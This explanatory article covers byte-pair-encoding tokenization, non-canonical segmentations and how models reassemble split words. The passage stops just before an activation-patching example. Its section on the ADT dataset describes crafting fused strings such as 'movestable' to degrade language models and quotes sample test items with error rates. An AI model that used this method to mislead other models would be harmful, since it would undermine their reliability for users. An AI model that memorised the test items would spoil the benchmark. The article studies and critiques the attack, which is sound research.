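# How constructed words exploit byte-pair-encoding tokenizers, and how to defend against it

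## How does a byte-pair-encoding tokenizer cut text into tokens?

A tokenizer converts text into the numbers a language model computes on. It cuts every input into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Most current tokenizers build this list with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which joins neighbouring characters into longer and longer pieces, starting with those that appear together most often in a large sample of text. BPE uses only these frequencies, not a dictionary or grammar. Common words usually stay whole, but an invented word, a respelled word or two words run together may be cut into pieces that no reader would choose. The model then has to build a meaning from fragments that have unrelated meanings or none. The cutting procedure determines whether this happens to a given word, and it is simple enough to carry out by hand.

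Models split words into smaller units because no list of whole words is complete. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted BPE to address this problem in machine translation. Systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could neither translate nor produce any others. Their sample of 100 rare German words contained 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent ending such as *süßlich* ("sweetish"), most of which a translator could handle part by part. Single characters or bytes would also cover every word, but they make sequences much longer. According to Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, subwords, which are units between the character and the word, became the norm because these longer sequences require more computation in training and use.

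### From a string to a row of vectors

In pre-tokenization, the tokenizer first splits the text into chunks called pre-tokens, usually at spaces and punctuation marks. It then applies BPE to each pre-token separately, so no token can span two pre-tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the consequences. In most tokenizers, "New York" cannot be a single token, however common the pair is. GPT-2's splitting rules break "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", but those of the multilingual model BLOOM do not force that split. GPT-4's rules divide long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7".

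The boundary matters less in text with few or no spaces, because splitting at spaces leaves BPE very long stretches to work on. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) mentions Thai, Chinese and Japanese, as well as program code stripped of all unnecessary whitespace. Tokenizers in common use still keep the boundary, but some recent designs drop it. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SuperBPE first learns subwords and then permits merges across spaces, and BoundlessBPE joins neighbouring pre-tokens once each has become a single token.

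After cutting the text into tokens, the tokenizer looks up each token's number in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, "Hello" has the number 15496, and "World" with a space in front has 2159 (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024, *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism*). The model uses each number to select a row from its embedding table, which holds one learned vector for every vocabulary entry, and computes with those vectors. The numbers don't record how tokens are spelled, so nothing in 15496 shows that "Hello" starts with an H. If a vocabulary contains "dogs" as one token, its vector has no built-in connection with the vector for "dog". If the tokenizer instead cuts the word into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it learned about "dog" but has to combine two vectors.

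### Learning the merges and applying them

Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a method of data compression. It finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes, replaces that pair everywhere with a byte that doesn't appear in the data, records the substitution in a table, and repeats. *LLBPE* (2026), a paper on running BPE on graphics processors, illustrates this with the string aaabdaaabac. Replacing aa with Z gives ZabdZabac, replacing ab with Y gives ZYdZYac, and replacing ZY with X gives XdXac. The string is now five symbols long instead of eleven, and no pair repeats.

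Sennrich and his co-authors kept the counting and joining but wanted the joined pieces themselves, as a vocabulary. Training a tokenizer in their manner goes as follows:

1. Split the sample text, or corpus, into pre-tokens and count how often each distinct one occurs.
2. Write each pre-token as a row of single characters. These characters form the starting vocabulary.
3. Count all pairs of adjacent pieces, giving each pre-token the weight of its frequency.
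4. Join the most frequent pair wherever it occurs. Add the new piece to the vocabulary and the pair to the end of the list of merge rules.
5. Return to step 3 until the vocabulary has the desired size.

The final vocabulary is as large as the starting one plus the number of merges, which is the only setting the designer has to choose. After training, the list of merge rules never changes. Encoding a new text replays it:

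1. Split the text into pre-tokens and each pre-token into single characters.
2. Among the adjacent pairs now present, find the one whose merge rule stands earliest in the list. If it occurs several times, take the leftmost.
3. Join that pair and return to step 2. Stop when no rule fits any pair.
4. Replace each remaining piece with its number.

Only a pair's rank in the existing list of rules matters during encoding, so a pair that occurs a hundred times in the new text may still stay apart. Software libraries differ slightly in step 2. Google's SentencePiece looks for the highest-ranking rule again after every join, while the HuggingFace implementation of GPT-2's tokenizer applies one rule until it no longer fits and then moves on. Berglund and van der Merwe proved that both give the same result as long as every piece longer than one symbol in a rule is the product of an earlier rule. Rules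 learned from a corpus always meet that condition.

### A tokenizer small enough to run by hand

The sample code of Sennrich and colleagues uses a corpus of four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Their code also marks the end of each word, but the following calculation omits that mark. The starting vocabulary is the 26 letters, and if two pairs are equally frequent, the one that occurs first in the corpus is merged first.

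In the opening count, e+s and s+t lead with 9 each, since both "newest" and "widest" contain them. Next comes w+e with 8, then l+o and o+w with 7. The first seven merges are these:

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New token | Equally frequent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | s + t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | none |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | o + w |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | none |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | e + w, w + est |
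| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | w + est |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest | none |

The pair w+e has the third-highest count at the start but is never merged. Merge 1 joins the second e of "newest" to the s after it, which leaves w+e only in the two copies of "lower" and reduces its count from 8 to 2. Each merge can change the counts used for later merges in this way, so breaking an early tie differently can change the rest of the list.

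The vocabulary now has 33 entries. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, starts as l, o, w, e, s, t. Rule 1 joins e and s, rule 2 adds the t, rule 3 joins l and o, and rule 4 adds the w. Rules 5 to 7 don't apply, so the result is [low, est]. A linguist would split the word in the same place, but the tokenizer does so only because "est" ends two frequent words in the corpus. "Lower" is in the corpus, yet it becomes [low, e, r] because e+r occurred only twice, too rarely to produce a rule.

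Once training ends, four of the seven new tokens no longer appear in the tokenized training corpus. Every "es" is now part of an "est", and "lo", "ne" and "new" have been merged into "low" and "newest". The four tokens stay in the vocabulary because the longer tokens are built from them. In real data, Sennrich and colleagues found that "safeguar" occurred only inside "safeguard". Shi and colleagues found that BPE used only 52.9% of a one-million-entry vocabulary on English web text. A model learns little about a token that rarely appears in tokenized text, and this is one source of glitch tokens, which a model cannot handle reliably.

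### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

BPE is deterministic. The same string always yields the same tokens, and because merges stop at spaces, a word between two spaces gets the same tokens in every sentence, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. The sequence BPE produces for a string is its canonical tokenization. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the string is non-canonical.

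For "newest" the toy tokenizer returns the single token [newest], but its vocabulary also contains smaller tokens that can spell the word. The first half can be [new], [ne, w] or [n, e, w], and the second half [est], [es, t] or [e, s, t]. These combine into nine non-canonical segmentations, which with [newest] makes ten valid segmentations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents such a set as a diagram with a node for every position in the string and an edge for every token that leads from one position to a later one. Each path from the first node to the last is a segmentation. Counting the paths backwards from the end gives the total without listing them, and researchers can use the same counts to sample a segmentation uniformly at random.

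The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text because choices in separate places multiply. The small vocabulary allows ten segmentations of "newest", so two copies of the word have 10 × 10 = 100, and ten copies have ten billion. A string of n characters has at most 2 to the power n − 1 segmentations, because each of the n − 1 gaps between characters either has a cut or doesn't. "Newest" has five gaps, so its upper limit is 32.

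Different segmentations of the same text are different inputs to the model. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists five ways to encode "Hello World" with one vocabulary; one gives the numbers 13586, 137 and 255, another 320, 7363 and 255. In ordinary training, a model receives only the canonical sequence. The probability of a text is in principle the sum of the probabilities of all its segmentations, so counting only the canonical one could be a serious error. But experiments in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical sequence was in practice the most likely one and accounted for nearly the whole sum.

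Geng and colleagues describe a way to test whether a sequence is canonical by undoing all merges, running the encoder again and comparing the result with the original. For example, [new, est] fails because the encoder merges its six letters into [newest]. Models can produce non-canonical sequences themselves, since they write one token at a time and nothing forces them to choose "newest" over "new" followed by "est". *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, for BPE and two other common tokenizers, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever token follows. One such choice therefore makes the entire output non-canonical, which would explain why long outputs are affected more often than short ones.

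A constructed word differs from a non-canonical tokenization, although both give the model unusual pieces. When a user types an invented word into a chat window, the tokenizer returns the canonical tokenization of that string, however odd the cuts look. To present "newest" as [new, est], someone has to bypass the tokenizer and feed in token numbers directly. Experiments that do this isolate the effect of the cut because the text stays identical, whereas experiments with invented or misspelled words change both the text and the cut.

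### How WordPiece and Unigram would cut the same word

Two other subword tokenizers, WordPiece and Unigram, also use a fixed vocabulary, but they don't apply an ordered list of merge rules. With the toy vocabulary, for example, BPE applies rule 1 and then rule 2 to "nest" and returns [n, est]. It never joins n and e because that rule ranks fifth, and by then the e is already part of est.

WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's language model BERT, reads a word from left to right and always takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu et al., 2020) gives the example "johanson", which may become [johan, ##son], where ## marks a piece that continues a word. If the toy vocabulary also has its entries in this continuing form, the longest match at the start of "nest" is "ne". No token matches the remaining "st" as a whole, so the result is [ne,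 ##s, ##t]. WordPiece never revises a match, so it cannot use the token "est" once it has taken "ne". If no piece fits at some point in a word, the tokenizer replaces the entire word with a special "unknown" token, including the parts it had already matched.

Without the continuation marks, [ne, s, t] is a sequence that a BPE encoder would never return, even though no merge rule fits any of its pairs. Geng and colleagues call this a tokenization with the wrong merge order. They distinguish it from a sequence such as [new, est], where a merge rule could still join two pieces.

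Unigram weighs whole segmentations against each other. Every token has a probability, and the probability of a segmentation is the product of those of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × … × p(x_M)

The Unigram tokenizer returns the segmentation with the highest product of token probabilities. Suppose that "n" has a probability of 0.02, "est" 0.06, "ne" 0.04, and "s" and "t" 0.03 each. Then [n, est] scores 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, and [ne, s, t] scores 0.04 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000036, about 33 times less. Unigram therefore returns the same segmentation as BPE, though for a different reason. If the probability of "est" were below 0.0018, Unigram would return [ne, s, t], as WordPiece does. Each additional token multiplies the product by another small number, so Unigram tends to use few tokens, but it doesn't always choose the fewest.

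Its training also removes tokens from the vocabulary instead of adding them as BPE does. Kudo's procedure starts with a vocabulary that is far too large, estimates each token's probability, calculates how much worse the model would fit the corpus without that token, and discards the least useful ones, for example a fifth in each round. Single characters always stay. Because the method assigns a probability to every segmentation, it can also pick different segmentations of the same text at random, whereas standard BPE always produces the same one. Kudo used this random sampling to vary the training data of translation models.

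### Bytes, spaces and capital letters

A vocabulary that starts from letters cannot represent characters missing from the corpus. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer of Google's T5 model has no token for curly braces, which makes the model a poor choice for many programming languages. Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 uses, avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, writes every character as one to four bytes, so the tokenizer can split any string without needing an "unknown" token. However, token boundaries can fall inside a character. The Chinese character 你 ("you") consists of three bytes, and GPT-2 splits it into one token for the first two and another for the third.

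Instead of the end-of-word mark used in 2015, GPT-2 and many later tokenizers include the space before a word in its token, so "World" after a space and "World" at the start of a text are different strings with different tokens. A word is therefore only guaranteed the same tokens if the character before it stays the same. A bracket, a quotation mark or a missing space can give a familiar word an unfamiliar tokenization.

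Capital letters have the same effect, because a tokenizer treats H and h as different characters. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2 model cuts "Hawaii" into two tokens, "Hawai" and "i", but cuts "hawaii" into four, "ha", "w", "ai" and "i". The capitalised name probably appeared often enough in the corpus to produce a merge rule for "Hawai", while the lowercase spelling was too rare to produce one for "hawai".

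### Fragmentation as a measure

The number of tokens per word measures fragmentation, or how finely a tokenizer cuts text. Meister and others call the average over a body of text "fertility", where 1.0 means one token per word. The compression rate, the amount of text per token, is roughly the inverse of fertility. The toy corpus has 16 words and 79 letters, so it has 4.9 tokens per word before the first merge. After the seventh merge, it has 29 tokens, or 1.8 per word.

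An average like this is a poor guide to how many tokens a single rare word takes. Eleven of the 16 words in the toy corpus are now single tokens, while "widest" still takes four: [w, i, d, est]. Rarer words also tend to take more tokens in real vocabularies. According to Berglund and van der Merwe, GPT-2 has a token for every word of "taking a ride on a boat", but it splits "aboard" into "ab" and "oard" and "vessel" into "ves" and "sel". Whether a word is rare depends on the corpus used to train the tokenizer. A tokenizer trained on web text with many copies of the typo "teh" may well have a single token for it, while one trained on carefully edited text would not.

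Tokenizers with larger vocabularies split text into fewer, longer tokens, because more merges turn more words into single tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, Llama-2's about 32,000 and Llama-3's about 128,000. These differences make models harder to compare by their average error per token, since their tokens differ in length. Researchers often divide the total error by the number of bytes instead, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed that this does not remove the tokenizer's influence. Among untrained models, those with a BPE vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens got the best score on English web text.

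Fragmentation also does not measure where the cuts fall. [low, est] and a hypothetical [lowe, st] both count as two tokens, but only [low, est] keeps the parts of the word intact. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", with neither "north" nor "east" among the pieces. Their other example, "patrolling", splits into just two tokens, "pat" and "rolling", which are both ordinary English words unrelated to patrols.

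## How can the form of a word force an unexpected split?

Llama-2 splits "northeastern" so that one token, "he", joins the h of "north" to the e of "eastern". BPE usually joins a sequence of letters that was frequent in its training corpus wherever it appears in a new string, even when the letters span two component words.

The toy tokenizer does the same to the invented string "shoestall". Rule 1 joins e and s, rule 2 adds the t, and no other rule applies, so the result is [s, h, o, est, a, l, l]. A reader could take the string as "shoes tall" or "shoe stall", and the token "est" crosses the word boundary in both readings. A space would have prevented this, since merges stop there. "Shoes tall" gives [s, h, o, es] and [t, a, l, l], and "shoe stall" gives [s, h, o, e] and [s, t, a, l, l]. Not counting the space, these are eight and nine tokens. The fused string has only seven, so it is less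 fragmented even though its tokens match the words less well.

The crossing token can also be a complete word. If someone writes "new estate" without the space, the toy tokenizer returns [newest, a, t, e], and the model receives a token for "newest", which has nothing to do with the text. In vocabularies like GPT-2's, the missing space also rules out the usual mid-sentence token for the second word, because that token includes the space before it. An invented hybrid such as "superbizarre" can produce a misleading token even without a missing space, because it begins with the letters of "superb".

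### Boundary-crossing tokens in ordinary text

Tokens that cross word boundaries are common in ordinary Chinese sentences because the script puts no spaces between words. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared token boundaries with word boundaries in 1,000 entries from the Chinese Wikipedia. Depending on the tokenizer, between 14% and 25% of the word boundaries lay inside a token. For example, 是一个 ("is a") is two words but a single token. A larger Chinese vocabulary did not lower the rate. Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and a rate of 24.5%, while Tencent's Hunyuan has 45,131 and a rate of 24.9%. The word boundaries came from an automatic segmenter, so the exact figures depend on how it divides text into words.

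In German, which has spaces but builds long compounds, the rate ranged from 3% to 38%. *Eigelb* ("egg yolk") consists of *Ei* ("egg") and *gelb* ("yellow"), but one tokenizer cuts it into "E", "igel" ("hedgehog") and "b". In program code, where tokenizers freely merge punctuation marks, every tokenizer except that of Google's Gemma put more than half of the boundaries after a punctuation mark inside a token.

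A token like 是一个 ("is a") probably does little harm as long as it stays whole, since the model has been trained on it often. Errors appear when a text ends in the middle of the token. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. When that beginning ended after 它是 ("it is"), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B continued with 群岛 ("archipelago") and left out 一个 ("a"). When it ended one character earlier, the model completed the sentence correctly. In training, 是 followed by 一个 had appeared as one token, so a separate 是 was evidence that 一个 would not come next. Across models, accuracy fell by 60% to 95% when the supplied text ended inside a token, and larger models did no better.

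Misplaced cuts can also affect how a model classifies words. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested three models on 12 European languages and found that the models categorized words less reliably when token boundaries and suffixes did not line up. Many Chinese characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which hints at their meaning, and characters that share a radical tend to begin with the same token. When tokens and radicals did not match, the models also made systematic errors in picking the character that did not belong in a group.

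### Changing the string or changing only its tokens

Removing the space from "shoe stall" gives "shoestall", which has different canonical tokens. Anyone who can type can make this change, and many people make similar ones by accident. *perturber* (2026), a service for testing models on altered text, offers space removal along with stretched spellings, changed capitals and invisible characters inserted between letters. All of these change the tokens but leave the text readable to people.

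If a model misreads "shoestall", the cause may be the odd tokens or the missing space, which makes the string harder for anyone to read. When researchers instead bypass the tokenizer and feed in "newest" as [new, est], the string stays the same, so any new error must come from the changed split.

Experiments that change only how a text is split into tokens do not establish how a model copes with a change to the text itself, such as a missing space. *Broken Tokens?* found that models trained to follow instructions keep most of their performance when researchers randomly split the same English text into different tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that the amount of performance kept varies widely across 27 languages.

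Some non-canonical sequences arise unintentionally. In Xu and colleagues' repetition task, the tokenizer processed the supplied text normally, but that text and its correct continuation together formed a sequence the tokenizer would never have produced. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes two ways models produce such sequences in their own output: they replace a word's token with the version that lacks the leading space, or they write the space and the word as two tokens. In both cases, the text can look the same to a reader.

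### The ADT dataset

The best-known attempt to turn boundary-crossing tokens into a test comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*. Their Adversarial Dataset for Tokenizer (ADT) belongs to the first kind of experiment, since it works through the text alone. Each item consists of a sentence with a fused string in it and a question whose answer lies in that string. The researchers began with a token from a model's vocabulary, which they call the trap word, and added letters so that part of it would also fit into a neighbouring word. They did this in three ways:

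| Letters added | Trap word | Fused string | Tokenizer's cut | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | stable | movestable | move, stable | moves, table |
| After | driven | drivenothing | driven, othing | drive, nothing |
| On both sides | this | sixthisland | six, this, land | sixth, island |

The first part, ADT-Human, has 58 manually written questions: 44 in Chinese, eleven for each of four vocabularies, and 14 in English, seven each for Llama-3 and Mixtral. One English question tells the model that a man "movestable to another place" and asks what he is doing. A Chinese question gives the sentence 客户端起杯子和老板干杯, "the customer raises a glass and drinks a toast with the boss", and asks who is drinking with the boss. The first three characters, 客户端, also form the word for client software.

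The Chinese sentence needed no changes because Chinese is written without spaces between words, which is the main reason it is more exposed than English. For the English items, Wang and colleagues had to delete spaces. They add that English builds many words with prefixes and suffixes, so a tokenizer can often divide a word into sensible parts.

The researchers built the second part, ADT-Auto, with an automated search limited to Chinese. It went through the 24,953 Chinese tokens of Qwen-7B for pairs of words where the end of the first and the start of the second form another token, the trap word. The characters left over on either side also had to be tokens, and the two words together could not be a token. This produced 1,764,692 pairs. The researchers drew 8,000 at random and had GPT-4 write a sentence and a question for each. They then gave the questions to a model and kept the items where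 the trap word appeared as a token in both the sentence and the model's answer. Three rounds of this left 894 items, which a manual review reduced to 231.

The error rates below are percentages. Where two are given, the first is for a copy of the model run on the researchers' own machines, and the second is for the same model accessed through an online interface (API).

| Model | ADT-Human, Chinese (44 questions) | ADT-Human, English (14) | ADT-Auto (231) |
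|---|---|---|---|
| Chatglm3-6B | 97.7 | – | 67.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 93.2 / 97.7 | – | 63.6 / 72.3 |
| Yi-34B | 84.1 / 81.8 | – | 39.0 / 34.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 90.9 / 90.9 | – | 80.1 / 69.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.5 / 81.8 | – | 40.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 92.9 / 85.7 | – |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 64.3 / 42.9 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | – | 92.9 / 85.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 64.3 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 38.5 |
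| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.4 | 64.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-max | 88.6 | – | 32.5 |
| step-1-8k | 54.5 | – | 26.0 |
| moonshot-v1-8k | 72.7 | – | 26.0 |
| ERNIE-3.5-8K | 63.6 | – | 22.1 |

Every open model failed all the Chinese questions built from its own vocabulary. ADT-Auto was easier throughout, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the plainer sentences GPT-4 writes.

### Does the bad split cause the wrong answer?

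A bad split is not enough to produce a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that incorrect tokenization keeps models from understanding the input, but their own data suggest that this is too simple. Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B share a Chinese vocabulary. In the local runs on ADT-Auto, the small model got 185 questions wrong and the large one 93, so there were at least 92 questions that only the large model answered correctly. When the researchers examined such questions, they found the same incorrect tokens in both models. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers a likely reason, namely that models can rebuild words internally even from single characters.

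The error rates are also a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because the procedure selected for them. An item entered ADT-Auto only after a model's answer had contained the trap word, and the three rounds gave each item more than one chance to qualify. The instructions also asked GPT-4 for questions that would lead the respondent to confuse the trap word with the real words. Even so, only 894 of the 8,000 pairs (11%) passed the automatic filter. This share is more informative than Qwen-7B's 80% error rate on the final set, but it is still not a clean failure rate, since some pairs must have dropped out because the tokenizer happened to cut the sentence correctly.

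Wang and colleagues assume part of their conclusion in how they score answers. They count any answer containing a trap word as both wrong and proof of a wrong segmentation. But a person who misread 客户端 would give the same answer without having a tokenizer, and a model that copied the whole sentence would repeat the trap word whether or not it had understood it. The inference is weaker still for GPT-4o and the other closed models. The researchers took no trap words from these models' vocabularies, so a trap word chosen for Qwen may not be a single token in GPT-4o.

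Many of the sentences would confuse people too. One English item joins the first two words of "but tons of work" to produce "buttons of work". Reading "buttons" as one word is not a tokenizer error, because the string now spells that word. In one Chinese item, a boss prefers 于经理 ("Manager Yu") to Manager Wang. Here 于 is a surname, but after this verb it would normally be a preposition, and readers only recognize the surname when they reach the second manager.

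People find such strings difficult to read. According to *Reading without spaces*, earlier experiments found that people read text about 40–70% more slowly without spaces. In *The Influence of Contextual Predictability on Word Segmentation in Chinese Reading*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 76 people reading overlapping Chinese strings such as 花生长, which can divide into "peanut" and "grow" or into "flower" and "grow".

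People also disagree about where Chinese words end. Native speakers often mark different word boundaries in the same sentence, as *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* notes, and *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) points to inconsistencies in the reference segmentations that researchers use to grade software. The "human tokenization" that ADT compares with the tokenizer's split is therefore one of several defensible divisions. The intended meaning is still usually clear, and a careful, unhurried reader would probably get most of the questions right, though ADT has no human score to check this against.

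The hand-written part is also very small, with only 14 English questions, each worth seven percentage points. Llama-3-70B missed nine of them when run locally and six through the API. On ADT-Auto, the two versions of Qwen-7B differed by 25 questions and those of Baichuan2 by 20, in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 on ADT-Human, but in English the gap is a single question, and GPT-4o did better on the larger ADT-Auto.

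Wang and colleagues don't report either of two comparisons that would have separated the effect of the cut from the difficulty of the sentence. The simpler one is to ask the English questions again with the spaces restored, to see how many a model gets wrong anyway. The other is to keep the string "movestable" but feed the model [moves, table] instead of [move, stable]. If the errors disappeared, the cut would be the cause, and if they stayed, the missing space would be.

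### Evidence from later models

ADT's error rates describe systems that were current in 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The large gap between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger models would do better, but that is still a guess.

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, criticise ADT for covering only one kind of task and for relying on artificial errors such as "movestable". They tested whether models fail more often on ordinary text when it contains badly split words. Their most successful measure gives a split word a higher penalty when the model assigns its pieces a lower probability in that context. Across seven tasks and four models, wrong answers were associated with significantly higher penalties in 17 of the 28 task-model combinations. Counting the split words gave a significant result in 12.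 On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, neither measure showed a significant effect for any of the four models.

These are correlations. Tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, and a question full of rare words may be harder for reasons unrelated to its tokens. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization one weak cause among many, and note that models also make mistakes on inputs with no split words.

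The closest later experiment with altered strings, *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), adds spaces, whereas ADT removes them. It tested eight model variants on legal contracts, code changes and mathematical problems with spaces inserted inside words, so that "international" might become "int er nation al". The share of broken-up words rose in eleven steps, from clean text to text with a space after every letter. The models did worst at intermediate levels and partly recovered when every letter was separated. Fully separated text has the most cuts, so the number of cuts alone cannot explain the errors.

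## How does a model put the pieces of a word back together?

A language model can usually handle a word that the tokenizer splits badly, such as "northeastern". Its first layers combine the pieces into one representation of the word, a process called detokenization. If detokenization fails, the later layers process fragments instead of a whole word. Researchers can follow the process by examining the model's internal vectors.

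A model keeps one vector, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. The hidden state starts as the token's row in the embedding table, and each layer updates it in two main steps. Attention copies information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into that of the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called the feed-forward network, then processes each hidden state separately. Both steps add their output to the hidden state.

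Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the hidden state of a word's first piece cannot contain anything about the pieces that follow. A word can only come together fully at its last token. If a researcher feeds "newest" to a model as [new, est], detokenization goes roughly like this:

1. The embedding table supplies one vector for "new" and one for "est". Neither contains information about the other.
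2. In an early layer, attention copies information about "new" into the hidden state of "est".
3. The MLP combines this information with what the hidden state already contained and moves the result towards a representation of "newest".
4. Later layers use the hidden state at "est" as if it belonged to the whole word.

### The inner lexicon

Much of this picture comes from two 2024 studies. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) artificially split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vector in the embedding table was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the closest vector at layer 15 was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's vector was the closest in at least one layer. The model did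 worse on misspellings such as "develoment", which the tokenizer cuts into "de", "vel" and "oment", and arrived at the correctly spelled word in 66% of cases.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vector in the table to compare with. For these, Kaplan and his co-authors inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model reproduced 77.4% of the words from the hidden state of at least one layer, although it had never received such a vector as input. They concluded that the model has an inner lexicon, a set of words it can represent as units, that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

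The repetition prompt did not recover the remaining 22.6% of the multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the inner lexicon may not contain them. Alternatively, the model may represent some of them in a form that the prompt cannot bring out. The figure is for Llama-2-7B, and newer models in the same study, including Llama-3-8B, recovered more.

The study also examined the separate roles of attention and the MLPs. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece of a two-token word attended to the first piece much more than a single-token word attended to the word before it. From layer 3 on, the second piece mostly attended to the first less than a single-token word attended to the word before it. To test the MLPs, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that resembled the full word, which affected about 5% of the layers.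 The recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

The deletions also made the model worse at answering questions about a word. Llama-2-7B correctly named a country's capital 95% of the time when the country's name was intact and 88% of the time when it was split. Deleting random MLP outputs reduced the 88% to 74%, and deleting the outputs that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%.

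In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found signs of the attention stage in GPT-2 without running the model. They used the weights of its first layer to calculate which earlier tokens each token would attend to most. The layer has several attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel. In one of them, the highest-scoring earlier token for "tarian" was "Liber", and for "iens" it was "sap", as in "sapiens". A separate part of the calculation, which depends only on position, gave higher scores to nearby tokens. Together, these two effects direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

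Feucht and colleagues looked for evidence of an inner lexicon in the information that disappears from hidden states. They trained simple classifiers to identify a token, or the ones just before it, from a hidden state. The classifiers worked well on most tokens in the early layers, but on the last token of a multi-token word, their accuracy dropped sharply within a few layers, as if the representation of the word had overwritten its pieces. The same happened with names like "Star Wars".

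Feucht and her co-authors then used this "erasure" to score token sequences and list the inner lexicon. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Fewer than half were multi-token words or names, and the list contained under 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. Erasure is therefore a poor way to find out which words a model knows, though it is still good evidence that models form such units.

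### Why "advance" plus "d" fails

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed account of detokenization so far. Like Kaplan's group, they split single-token words artificially, so that they could compare each split with the intact word. They call their measure canonicity. It is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece of the split word and the hidden state of the same word as a single token:

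canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (‖h_split‖ × ‖h_whole‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter take both vectors from the second-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes hidden states to predict the next token.

One of their examples is "advanced". After [ad, vanced], Llama-2-7B predicted almost the same continuations as after the intact word, including "technology". After [advance, d], it predicted "raft" and "iet", which would turn the final "d" into "draft" or "diet". The model had treated the "d" as the start of a new word, even though this split looks far more natural to a reader because it separates a verb from its ending.

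Other words show the same contrast:

| Word | Better cut (canonicity) | Worse cut (canonicity) | Likeliest continuation after the worse cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh, own (0.96) | show, n (0.29) | ights |
| median | med, ian (0.92) | media, n (0.26) | ation |
| cried | c, ried (0.92) | cr, ied (0.29) | ie |
| gender | g, ender (0.98) | ge, nder (0.36) | 8 |

Busigin and Pinter chose these examples from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst cuts. These extreme cases show that a cut between meaningful parts does not guarantee success, but they do not establish that natural-looking cuts generally do worse.

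[advance, d] probably failed because "d" can begin or end thousands of words, whereas "vanced" occurs in hardly any word other than "advanced". But the last piece cannot be the only factor. [po, or] and [err, or] both end in "or", yet the model reconstructed "poor" with a canonicity of 0.91 and "error" with only 0.48.

Canonicity also predicts the model's behaviour across the whole set of splits. The split and intact versions of a word led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. The prediction is imperfect, and Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model could represent a split word in a different but equally useful way, which their measure would count as a partial failure.

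### Exchanging parts of two runs

Pairs like "poor" and "error" allowed Busigin and Pinter to find out where in the model the pieces come together. They used activation patching, which means copying an intermediate result from one run of a model into another. For this pair, it works as follows:

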